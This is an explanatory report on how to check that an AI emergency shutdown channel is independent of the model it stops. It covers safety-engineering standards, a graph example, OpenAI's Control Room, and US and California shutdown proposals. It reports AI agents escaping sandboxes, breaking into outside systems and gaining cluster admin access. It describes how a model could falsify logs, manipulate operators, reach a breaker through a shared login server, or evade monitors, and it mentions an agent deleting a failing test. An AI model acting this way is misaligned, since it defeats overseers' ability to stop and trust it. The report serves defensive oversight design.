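# Verifying that an emergency shutdown channel is independent of the AI system it controls

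## What an emergency control channel is and what independence means

An emergency control channel is everything between the decision to stop a system and the physical or logical act that stops it. Refineries and nuclear reactors have had such channels for decades. For an artificial intelligence (AI) model running in a datacenter, the channel might include the software that cancels the model's jobs, small computers that can switch servers off remotely, the circuit breakers that feed the racks, and the people who give and carry out the order. Developers and governments want at least one channel that works even if the model does not cooperate. That channel must be independent of the model, meaning that nothing the model does can change whether or how the channel works. A causal path is any chain of influence that breaks this independence.

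Public debate mostly calls an emergency control channel a "kill switch". Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, a guide for policymakers, describe possible switches at many levels, from chips and buildings to software and networks. Each level has an owner with technical control over it, who may not be the model's developer. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) uses the term in its industrial sense, in which the ability to halt a process lies outside the process. That distinguishes a kill switch from corrigibility, a model's own disposition to accept correction from outside. The "external" switches that the paper tests blur this distinction. They need no access to the model's internals, but they work by inducing corrigible behavior, so they depend on the model's response.

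During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. By July 19, 2026, they had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the episode a "warning shot". An administrator can usually start and stop a cluster's jobs and decide who else can, so a stop command that relied on the cluster's own controls would have depended on systems the models could reach.

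Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, quoted in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, considers a local cutoff "probably technically trivial", a matter of unplugging a cable. That is about as short a channel as anyone could build, but someone has to know which cable to unplug, and the order has to reach that person. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the simple argument for switching off depends on people being able to identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Independence is a further condition on the channel itself, and it does not help against copies of the model running elsewhere.

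### The path of a stop order

The process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, have a well-developed vocabulary for these channels. Their standard, IEC 61511, covers the safety-instrumented system (SIS), a separate set of sensors, logic and final elements that brings an industrial process to a safe state. For example, when pressure climbs in a tank, a sensor measures it, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve closes. The sensor and the comparison are the trigger, which decides that a stop is needed. The signal to the valve and the valve's closing are the trip, the act of stopping, and the valve is the final element, the device that carries out the trip. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017), the first part of the standard, counts every device from sensor to final element as part of the system, so a reliable computer does not make up for a valve that sticks.

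In a datacenter, a duty officer might decide that a model has to stop. The officer's order travels along a command path, perhaps a console and a network, or a phone call to someone in the building. Some logic then checks whether the officer has the authority to give the order and which machines it covers. If the check succeeds, the logic sends a command to the final element, such as a circuit breaker, which opens and cuts the current to the servers.

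The final element in this chain needs a source of energy to move, and it must interrupt the controlled system's own energy supply. A breaker on the grid side of a building's backup generators does not meet the second requirement. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which on-site backup power kept datacenters running after they lost their grid connection.

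A stop order is in-band if it travels over the same network and through the same software as the model's ordinary work, as when an operator cancels a job through the program that started it. An out-of-band order travels on a separate path from normal traffic. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) applies the term both to a network with its own cables and switches and to a virtual network, where management traffic shares physical links with everything else and only configuration keeps the two apart. The agency rates the virtual design as less secure but cheaper. Calling a channel out-of-band therefore does not establish that it is independent.

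A channel is fail-safe if losing its own power or signal stops the controlled system. Criterion 23 of the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, requires a reactor's protection system to fail into a safe state, or another state that its designers can show to be acceptable, if it is disconnected or loses energy. For AI, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that each datacenter chip could stop operating unless it received a fresh message from the authorities every minute.

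Fail-safe design causes an unwanted stop whenever the signal is lost. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis, who has contributed to the US committee on these standards since 1994, explains that engineers call this a spurious trip and class it as a safe failure. A dangerous failure stays hidden until the device is needed and does not work. Fail-safe design turns many dangerous failures into safe ones, but only when the fault stops the signal. It does not protect against a false signal that all is well, so Nitzberg's message would help only as long as the model could neither produce it nor arrange for its renewal.

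### Parts, information and people

The simplest kind of dependence is a shared part, such as a power feed, network switch or software library that both the model's servers and the stop channel rely on. When a single event or shared part disables several supposedly separate protections at once, engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they account for it in their reliability calculations. The NRC's Criterion 24 allows some sharing between the system that runs a reactor and the system that protects it, provided that when a shared component fails, what remains still meets every requirement for reliability, redundancy and independence.

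A channel can also depend on the model through commands and data, even when every part works. This happens whenever the channel takes in something the model can write or alter, such as a login request, a configuration file or a log. In a scenario described by Colgan and colleagues, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) sends falsified logs to the company running it for weeks, and the company's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

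Independence also depends on the people who design the channel, install its updates, test it and decide when to use it. Colgan and colleagues note that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce those who would otherwise order a shutdown. Even without ill intent, an engineer who follows a model's advice on how to configure the stop software gives the model a causal path into the channel.

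### A small example

A directed graph helps to find such paths. Points stand for the parts of a system, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first can change what the second does. Take six parts:

- the model (M)
- the job scheduler (J), software that assigns work to servers
- the login server (L), which checks who may give commands
- a management controller (C), a small separate computer that takes remote power commands
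- the breaker (B)
- the operator (O)

The datacenter's designers draw two ways to stop the model. In the first, the operator tells the scheduler to cancel the job: O → J → M. In the second, the operator tells the controller to open the breaker: O → C → B → M. The two routes have no equipment in common, and the controller sits on its own network. The designers left the login server out of the drawing because no stop order passes through it. Yet both the scheduler and the controller ask it whose orders to accept. The full list of arrows looks like this:

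| Arrow | What it stands for | If the controller keeps its own list of users |
|---|---|---|
| M → J | The model's work sends requests to the scheduler | stays |
| J → L | The scheduler sends requests to the login server | stays |
| L → J | The login server determines whose orders the scheduler accepts | stays |
| L → C | The login server determines whose orders the controller accepts | gone |
| O → J, O → C | The operator gives a stop order | stay |
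| J → M | The scheduler cancels the job | stays |
| C → B, B → M | The controller opens the breaker, which cuts the power | stay |
| M → O | The operator reads reports about the model | stays |

Following the arrows from M gives M → J → L → C → B, so the model has a path to the breaker through a route that looked separate. This does not prove that any model could use it. The arrow J → L means only that requests reach the login server, where a flaw or an overly broad permission might let them change something. But NSA warns about this arrangement because login and logging services that serve both networks create a "hop point" between them, and an intruder who compromises a shared login server can cross over. Even without an intruder, if the shared server crashes, neither the scheduler nor the controller can confirm the operator's authority, and both routes may fail together.

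Now the designers give the controller its own list of authorized users and cut its connection to the login server, which removes the arrow L → C. On the breaker route, no path from M reaches C or B any longer, except through the operator. The scheduler route is as exposed as before, since a single arrow leads from the model to the scheduler. CISA's *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*, which the US cybersecurity agency and its partners issued in December 2024 after a Chinese espionage campaign against telecommunications companies, recommends a similar remedy to network engineers. It calls for a physically separate management network and a login server for network equipment that has no link to the main corporate identity store.

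The result holds only for the parts on the list. If a technician updates the controller's software from a laptop on the ordinary network, the graph also needs points for the laptop and the network, and it may again contain a path from the model. Even if the graph shows no path, someone has to check it against the building.

### Why the trigger cannot be independent

One path remains after the redesign: M → O → C → B. The operator reads reports about the model and acts on them. The M → O arrow should stay, because an operator who knew nothing of the model's behavior could not tell when to stop it. An automatic trigger that monitors the model is also influenced by it, because the trigger has to react to what the model does. A tank's pressure influences a pressure sensor in the same way, but a model, unlike a tank, might behave differently because a monitor is present.

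Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI handles both the decision to stop a model (the trigger) and the stop itself (the trip). An AI monitor reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and alerts staff if something looks dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The trip is much faster. OpenAI's central stop system, *Control Room*, halts model output within 35 seconds of a decision. The trigger therefore accounts for most of the delay and all of the unavoidable dependence on the model. Triggers can also miss attacks. Axios reports that Anthropic, in work on its earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitoring ten times. The monitoring caught only eight of the attacks in every run and missed half of them in all ten.

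Full independence is therefore a reasonable demand only for the trip, and only when a person orders it. In the graph, such a trip is independent if, once the operator's decision is fixed at "stop", nothing the model does can change what the breaker does next. This is true if every path from M to B runs through O. The trigger needs other measures, such as how often it misses a real danger. A trigger could avoid depending on the model by not watching it at all, as with a timer that shuts everything down at midnight, but it would then miss an emergency at noon. Nitzberg points out that the person who gives the order may also have to do so before all the information is in.

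IEC 61511, an industrial standard for safety systems, allows a push button as an input but may not cover a shutdown ordered by a person. Marszal recounts a long-running dispute among committee members over whether the standard covers an operator who sees an alarm, checks a measurement and presses a button that closes a valve. Marszal says it covers only complete automatic loops from sensor to final element, and estimates that 99 percent of practitioners agree. The alarm then falls under a separate standard for alarm systems. On this reading, the human-ordered shutdown, which is the one part of an AI stop channel that could be fully independent, is outside the scope of the standard whose methods an assessor would most naturally borrow. Those methods may still be useful, but a developer could not simply offer compliance with the standard as evidence.

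### Random faults and capable agents

Those methods also work much better against random faults than against deliberate action. Kenexis gives the example of two switches in series, either of which can break a circuit. If the contacts of one weld together, the other still opens. Two unrelated welds at the same time are very unlikely, so the pair is much safer than a single switch. This reasoning fails if both switches are operated by one controller and a capable agent is acting against the shutdown, because the agent can defeat both switches by influencing that controller.

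The login server shows the same difference. If the designers had kept it and added an identical backup, both stop routes would survive a crash of either machine, and the system would be more reliable by the usual measures. But if the two machines copy accounts from each other, an unauthorized change on the first soon appears on the second, and the model still has a path to the breaker.

Colgan and colleagues apply the point to institutions. They say cutting the power becomes relevant when a developer will not act, when it cannot act, when an AI system has turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it, or when nobody can agree quickly enough that control is lost. A capable system could help bring about each of these conditions and would try to make them coincide, so it would be a mistake to treat them as unrelated and conclude that all four together are very improbable.

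The process-industry standard builds part of this limit into its definitions. Its failure probabilities cover random hardware faults, and Marszal calls it "a fool's errand" to use them for systematic failures, which a faulty design produces whenever the right circumstances occur. The standard's definition of human error excludes malicious acts. Its second edition brought attackers into scope by adding a requirement for a security risk assessment, but that assessment does not provide a failure rate for an attacker's choices.

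An engineer guarding only against random faults can accept a causal path if the events along it are rare enough. But a capable agent searching patiently might find in a week a flaw that chance would expose once in a century, so guarding against an agent requires evidence that no usable path exists. Computer scientists have a strict version of this requirement, called noninterference, under which one part's actions make no difference to what another part does. A design that leaves an agent no usable path can still be vulnerable to random faults. For example, two stop routes may share a power feed that the model has no means of touching. A storm could still knock out the feed and disable both routes, unless they are fail-safe.

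## Stop systems AI developers run and what proposed laws require

In November 2026 OpenAI described Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping the models at work on its research machines. It acts on inference, the step in which a model produces output. The company says it connects every research workload that uses inference, including data processing and agents attempting tasks during training and evaluation. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, gives a slightly narrower scope, in which the system covers all research on frontier models (the most capable ones) and OpenAI is still adding other research. The difference matters because a central system can stop only the jobs connected to it. OpenAI's public products run on a separate, more centralized architecture, where the company says it already has ways to take a model offline.

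### How Control Room stops a model

The AI monitor that alerts staff can also pause a job itself if a problem looks serious enough. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The job continues until its next inference request, when the inference engine (the software that runs the model) checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if the job is recorded as terminated.

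Control Room is also fail-safe in one respect. If it breaks down, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the engine refuses all requests that depend on it until the service is back. Taking Control Room offline would therefore stop the models it oversees, so a model could not keep itself running by crashing it.

The 35 seconds that OpenAI quotes is the longest a job can continue after Control Room receives a stop order. 凤凰网 explains that the delay comes from a cache in the permission check. The cache stores recent answers so that the engine does not have to recheck permission for every request, and a stored "allowed" can briefly outlast the stop order. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate. That would probably have a drawback, since stored permissions also let jobs continue through a brief fault in Control Room. With no cache, the same fault would stop every job at once,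 even with no stop order.

### What the stop shares with the model

The last step of the stop in this design is in-band, because it acts through the inference engine, which every research job also uses to do its work. This has an advantage, since a job could ignore a message asking it to quit but cannot generate text without the engine.

Control Room therefore does not need the model's consent. A developer can also train a model to accept shutdown, which makes it safer than a model that resists. But that training works by changing the model's inclinations, and it may fail in the emergency that calls for a stop. A thousand tests in which the model stopped on command give the developer evidence about the model, but very little about whether the channel would work if a model resisted. Evidence about the model and evidence about the channel belong in separate parts of any argument that a stop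 system is adequate.

The engine's refusal still depends on the engine running OpenAI's code and receiving an accurate answer about the job. In the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI's models gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. An assessor would want to know whether the people who administer those clusters can also change the engine or the record of which jobs have permission. If they can, a model that obtained their access would have a causal path to the final element. Refusing by default does not close that path, because it protects against a missing response from Control Room and against tampering that the engine can detect, but not against a false answer that looks genuine.

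OpenAI claims that Control Room keeps working when other systems fail and that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. These claims are about reliability and do not establish independence, which would require that no action by a model can change whether the engine refuses it. When the monitor pauses a job on its own, the model influences the trigger, so any claim of independence can cover only what happens after the monitor sends the stop order.

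Refusing inference also does not stop an ordinary program that an agent has already started on another machine, because that program does not need the model to continue. Nor would it stop a copy of the model on someone else's hardware, which would use a different engine that never requests authorization from Control Room. In both cases the company would need other means, such as cutting network connections or power.

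In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. A developer could include evidence of a stop channel's independence in this documentation. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and doubts that it can yet be as rigorous for AI, because new and unexpected behavior emerges at each level of capability. That difficulty applies less to a stop channel than to a model, because people designed the channel's software, machines and permissions, and an assessor can examine them without predicting what the model will do.

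### The delay in September

On September 20, 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the public internet from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it offline. The boundary that failed was the sandbox's network filtering, which had a gap, and the agent used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the sequence from the company's incident report:

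| Event | Time since the agent's first successful query |
|---|---|
| Monitoring raises an alert | about 12 minutes |
| A staff member acknowledges the alert | about 15 minutes |
| Staff end the run by hand | about 2 hours 40 minutes |

The trigger worked quickly, but the run did not stop automatically as OpenAI had expected. Safety engineers call this a dangerous failure, because the automatic trip failed when it was needed. The backup was a person, who knew of the alert within minutes, but the run went on for more than two hours.

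People may have spent some of those hours deciding whether the alert was serious, and some assuming that the automatic stop had already worked. Either way, the speed of the final element barely affected the outcome, because a 35-second trip is less than half a percent of the time between the first query and the end of the run. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm would have made far more difference. Applied to this alert, with a 35-second trip, it would have ended the run about 43 minutes after the first query.

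The 35-second figure also starts when Control Room receives an order, so it does not cover a case in which the alert goes out and no order follows. To cover that case, a developer would have to measure the whole interval from the alert to the last output and arrange for staff to see whether the job had really stopped.

OpenAI responded by suspending training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) adds that the company would resume only after validating its fixes and doing more adversarial testing, and that it abandoned the affected run and planned a new one. By November it had moved training offline, with an automatic stop if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An automatic stop failed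 in September, so records of this one working in regular tests would be better evidence than a description of its design.

This evidence covers only OpenAI's research machines, so outsiders can't learn from it how other developers' stop systems work. TechSpot reports that Anthropic has admitted to escapes too, in which its agents left a test environment and broke into three organizations.

### Matching the switch to the incident

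Control Room acts in software and belongs to the company that trains the model. The guide by Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) also covers other levels of intervention, where the switch may belong to someone else. Interventions at each level can be narrow or broad. On a network, an operator can block one address or cut the connections between many, and in a building, an operator can disconnect one chip or the whole datacenter. Broad interventions do more collateral damage.

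The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can block the criminal's network address or restrict access to the service. Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping an agent that has left its environment without the developer's knowledge may require several broader switches and more coordination among their owners. Whoever issues the order has to find out where the incident originates, which intervention would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that intervention and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked.

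Those questions take time to answer, and are hardest for large commercial systems. Stan, citing Bloomberg, reports that experts doubt one switch would be enough, because large models run in datacenters around the world that are designed to avoid any single point of failure. The developer may not control all of these datacenters. The redundancy that protects a service from power cuts also keeps it running if a shutdown is incomplete.

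The levels also differ in independence. A software switch is usually precise because the software can identify each job, but it tends to share machines and accounts with the model. A breaker that feeds a row of racks can't distinguish between jobs, so it stops everything running there, including other customers' work, but it may share much less with the model. A developer that wants both precision and independence will probably need more than one switch, and will have to show separately what the model can reach in each.

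### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Hugging Face breach led two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, to introduce a bill in July 2026. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), numbered H.R. 9917, would apply to companies that offer an AI system to others, earn at least $500 million a year from it, and developed it with computing power worth more than $100 million. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have 90 days after enactment to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical capability to:

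- stop a system's inference
- end users' access to it
- suspend access for an account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the system down

In writing the rule, the Secretary would have to consider graduated responses, scaled to the severity and urgency of the risk. A company might first slow the system or disable one of its capabilities, and shut it down only if that was not enough. It might also move operations that rely on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary would also have to consider whether such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure.

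The government could order a company to act once the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, and sabotage of or interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down. They also include a system hiding its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and any "loss-of-control scenario", such as a system subverting such a mechanism or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights, the numbers that make up the model.

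The drafters therefore expected that a system might attack its own stop channel, but the bill does not require the channel to be independent of the system. A company could meet the four requirements with software that runs on the same cluster, under the same administrator accounts, as the model it has to stop. If the model sabotaged that software, the Secretary could declare a covered incident and order a shutdown, but the company would have to use the mechanism that had just failed or find another way. The Secretary could write independence into the rule, or into the voluntary shutdown standards that CISA would have to publish within 180 days, but the bill does not require the Secretary to do either.

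After a shutdown order, the company must preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (the system's automatic records of its own activity), notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it has complied. The government must then verify compliance by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. These checks could establish that a particular shutdown took place, but not whether the next one would work. On-site inspection is stronger evidence than telemetry from the company's servers, because an inspector who sees that the hardware is off relies less on information the model could have altered.

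A violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it, which could weaken even the basic duty. This exception is reasonable for a missing log file, but it might also excuse a stop mechanism whose fault was discovered only when it failed in an emergency. Where the exception does not apply, penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders.

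The bill's definitions leave unclear which models it would cover. Covered incidents exclude those during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the models in the Hugging Face case had left. But that case began in internal cybersecurity tests, and the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the bill excludes the breach that prompted it. The exclusion is less likely to apply to the September incident, which happened in a training run, but that incident involved an internal research model. The revenue test counts what a company earned from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If that phrase means one particular system, an unreleased model would not meet the test, nor would a new one in its first year. The Secretary could revise the definitions of covered companies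 and systems by rule, but not the definition of an incident.

The bill has not become law. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues listed it among recent proposals. A rival Senate bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, would leave the companies in control of the switch. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked that bill in September.

### California's plan for outside checks

California has gone further on verification, though also only as a proposal. On September 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed executive order N-9-26, which gave a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a kill switch for frontier models among the subjects. An independent verification organization, an outside body that assesses AI systems under a state law Newsom had signed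 the week before, would continually check the switch's "efficacy". The order also asked the experts to consider placing these assessors inside the companies' laboratories.

Continuing checks would address the weakness that came to light in September. An automatic stop can fail silently after a software update, and an assessor who tests it every month has a good chance of finding the fault before an emergency. The federal bill doesn't provide for such checks, since its audit takes place only after an order.

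But "independent" here means that the assessor is independent of the company, and a switch can pass such an assessor's tests without being independent of the model. In the earlier datacenter example, the job scheduler and the breaker's controller both relied on one login server. If an assessor gave a stop order each month while the model did routine work, the breaker would open every time, and the assessor would truthfully report that the switch was effective. The model would still have a path to the breaker through the login server. To find that path, the assessor would have to examine what the switch depends on, and "efficacy" could be read to include or exclude that examination.

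The experts' recommendations appeared on November 18. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations would require companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" for shutting down their models, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Companies would also have to undergo independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, under baseline standards set by the state. Testing during training matters because the September agent was still in training when it reached the internet.

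*Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026) reports that developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, instead of the 15 days state law now allows. The state would license the auditors and could revoke the licenses of those who lacked independence or expertise. A demonstration is better evidence than a written protocol, but it proves less when the conditions are easy, as in a planned shutdown of a cooperative model at a quiet time.

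None of this is legally binding yet. California's legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on December 7, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law". The wording of those bills will determine whether verification covers the model's influence over the switch.

### The risk of a wrongful shutdown

Supporters of giving the government power to order shutdowns argue that a company might not act on its own. Under the California plan, the state could use this power when a developer refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Such a company may have a lot of revenue at stake and an interest in believing that the problem is small. Newsom compares leaving regulation to the companies with "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse", and the governor's office points to dozens of recent incidents in which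 models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Kennedy's bill leaves the decision with the companies and provides no remedy if one refuses.

Critics reply that the proposals grant a shutdown power before settling how to use it. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that lawmakers assume someone can recognize an imminent catastrophe and act on it, although no one has defined what evidence would justify a shutdown and the controls may be untested. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

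The federal bill partly supports this criticism. Its definition of loss of control includes any scenario in which a system pursues, outside testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, with no minimum level of harm. Read literally, that covers a coding agent that deletes a failing test so that its program appears to work. An order must be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out a shutdown in such a case, but the official who issues the order also judges whether it is proportionate.

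If that judgment is wrong, correcting it takes days. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to respond, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also go to a federal appeals court. A mistaken order could therefore keep a system offline for a week before the company got an answer, and any hospital or bank that relied on the system would have to manage without it. Suspending the order during an appeal would avoid that harm, but it would let a dangerous system run for the same week. The graduated scheme may be a better safeguard, because mistakenly slowing a system down does much less harm than mistakenly switching it off.

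The risk of wrongful shutdown also affects how engineers build the channel. A breaker that any technician can open by hand is hard for a model to block, but an intruder or a confused employee can open it too. Requiring a login and a second person's approval makes a wrongful stop less likely, but the shutdown then depends on a login server and another person, and the model may be able to influence either.

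## How safety engineering measures independence

The proposed shutdown laws would require a check that a switch works, but they do not specify how to measure its independence. Process engineers have a method for measuring independence. For decades they have had to decide how much a plant's safety-instrumented system (SIS) may share with the control system that runs the plant, and they can calculate how much a shared part reduces reliability.

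### Why plants keep the two systems apart

A plant's control system constantly adjusts valves, pumps and burners to keep the process within its normal range. Lundteigen and Rausand's university lecture slides, *Chapter 8. Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a storage tank whose control system regulates how fast it fills. If the control system opens the filling valve by mistake, the tank could overflow, so a safety instrumented system (SIS) with its own level sensor, logic and shutdown valve is there to stop the flow.

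If the SIS instead took its readings from the control system's sensor, and that sensor stuck at "half full", the control system would keep filling the tank and the SIS would not detect the problem. Engineers use the term "demand" for an event that requires the SIS to respond. A shared part is most dangerous when its failure both creates the demand and prevents the response. The 2003 edition of the process-industry standard IEC 61511, since replaced, warned that this can happen even without a shared part. If the two systems use similar equipment, whatever breaks the control system's sensor may already have broken the SIS's sensor.

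The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate?* (2017), an industry group's guide, adds practical reasons for separation. Engineers change the control system far more often than the SIS, and separation keeps those changes away from the safety functions. It also lets an assessor validate the SIS on its own and makes it easier to restrict access. Marszal of Kenexis says a combined system generally makes a plant "unrunnable", because staff would need formal approval every time they changed a set point, the value the control system aims for. AI developers probably change their clusters even more often than refineries change their controls. If they built a stop channel into a cluster, they would have to recheck the channel after every change that could affect it.

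### What IEC 61511 requires

The current version of the standard's first part is the 2016 second edition, which IEC amended in 2017. Its main rule on separation, clause 11.2.4, applies when the plant's owner does not intend to build the control system to the standard, which is nearly always the case. The SIS must then be separate from and independent of the control system, but only as far as necessary to avoid compromising the SIS's safety integrity, meaning its ability to work when needed. On Kenexis' podcast, Marszal calls this qualification "backpedaling". The 2003 clause had the same qualification but required the control system, rather than the SIS, to be separate and independent.

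Notes to the clause let the two systems exchange operating information. They also let the control system use the SIS's devices, if the designers can demonstrate that a failure of the control system would not compromise a safety function. Most of the information flows from the SIS to the control system, where operators can see it. But Marszal points out that bypass and reset commands routinely go the other way. A bypass suspends a safety function, for example during maintenance, and a reset allows the process to restart after a trip. An accidental bypass is a dangerous failure, because the function is off while the plant is still running. Even a plant that complies with the standard may therefore have a causal path from its control system into its SIS, and its engineers have to guard that path. A developer should expect any maintenance mode that suspends an AI stop channel to create a similar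 path, which also has to be guarded.

Other clauses cover sharing within the SIS. The standard grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. A SIL 1 function fails on between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 demands, and each further level is ten times stricter. On a fired heater, an industrial furnace, one fuel valve may have to close for high fuel pressure, low fuel pressure or low air flow. If the safety functions for these conditions have different SILs, the valve must meet the highest. Designers may also run an ordinary alarm on SIS hardware, but they must treat it as part of the SIS if a fault in it could disable a safety function.

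Designers must also assess common-cause failures, both among the protections and between the protections and the control system. Under Clause 9.4, they are to consider independence, diversity and physical separation. In Marszal's example, two flow sensors have no parts in common and connect separately to the same pipe, but the same sludge can plug both connections. Primatech's *Common Cause Failure in SIL Determination*, a note from another safety consultancy, warns that even experienced analysts may miss such causes, and that shared locations and shared people can be hard to eliminate.

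The standard requires a manual shutdown button, even if, as Marszal maintains, it does not cover a shutdown that a person orders. The 2003 text required a manual way to operate the final elements, independent of the SIS's logic, unless the plant's safety specification directed otherwise. An episode of Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025) on the current clause indicates that this independence is still required. If the SIS's computer fails, an operator can still close the valve. An AI developer could copy this rule by giving the duty officer a way to trip the final element without using the software that normally sends the command.

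### How much an ordinary control system can count for

A control system can also protect a plant, for instance by turning down a burner when a temperature rises too far. Clause 9.3 lets analysts count this as a protection but caps the credit at a risk reduction factor of 10, which means they must assume that the protection fails at least once in every ten demands. The superseded edition required a factor below 10.

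Clause 8.2.2 takes a similarly cautious approach, barring analysts from assuming that the control system causes dangerous failures less often than 10⁻⁵ times per hour, or about once in 11 years. Marszal concedes on Kenexis' podcast that this is pessimistic. In a plant with 100 control loops, it would mean about ten failures a year, far more than most plants see. One reason to accept the figure is that staff often change control systems without formal review. Another is that claiming a lower rate would amount to claiming SIL 1 performance, which would require the company to design, test and maintain the control system to the standard.

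An analyst must also limit how many roles the control system plays in one accident scenario. In a fired heater, liquid flows through tubes inside the firebox, and if the flow stops, the tubes can overheat and burst. Suppose a control loop fails and stops the flow. The same control system could sound an alarm about hot tubes and cut the burner to a minimum flame. The analyst may count only one of these protections, because the control system caused the problem. If a pump with its own switch had failed instead, the analyst could count both.

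Marszal has tested this rule with fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident. If two protections share only the control system's central processor, and have separate sensors, input cards, output cards and output devices, they can together reduce risk 100-fold, but not 1,000-fold. A backup controller that takes over when the first one fails does not count as independent, because the two share firmware, diagnostics and the switching mechanism. If the diagnostics miss the fault, the backup does not take over.

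The software that schedules and runs an AI model's jobs corresponds to a plant's control system. By analogy with clause 9.3, a developer could claim at most a tenfold risk reduction for a stop command built into that software, however well it performed in tests, unless all the software the command relies on was built to the safety standard. The figure of 10 comes from industrial practice and has no special meaning for AI, but the reasons for a cap still apply because developers change this software often and the model uses it constantly.

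### Calculating the chance that a stop fails

Engineers measure an SIS by its average probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work at the moment it is needed. The calculation uses three quantities:

- λ (lambda), the rate of dangerous faults that stay undetected until someone tests the device
- T, the time between tests
- β (beta), the share of those faults that have a common cause and therefore disable all the channels at once

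A channel here is one complete means of carrying out the trip. Immediately after a perfect test and any repair, the chance that the channel has a hidden fault is zero. After t hours it is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The chance therefore rises in a nearly straight line to λT just before the next test. A demand can come at any point in the interval, so the average is half the final value:

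PFD (one channel) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

Now add a second, identical channel that can carry out the trip alone. The trip fails only if both channels have failed. If their faults are independent, the chance of this after t hours is (λt)², and the average is:

PFD (two independent channels) = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3

Squaring the figure for one channel gives too low a result, (λT)²/4, because technicians test both channels on the same day. The two channels' failure probabilities therefore rise together, and both are above average late in the interval between tests.

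The independence assumption is the weak point of this formula. K. N. Fleming introduced the usual correction, the β-factor model, in 1975, according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Chapter 10. Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*. It divides λ into two parts. Faults that affect one channel alone occur at the rate (1 − β)λ, and faults that disable both occur at the rate βλ. The common faults act like a single extra part on which both channels depend, so they contribute to the PFD in the same way as a single channel:

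PFD (two channels with common faults) ≈ ((1 − β)λT)²/3 + βλT/2

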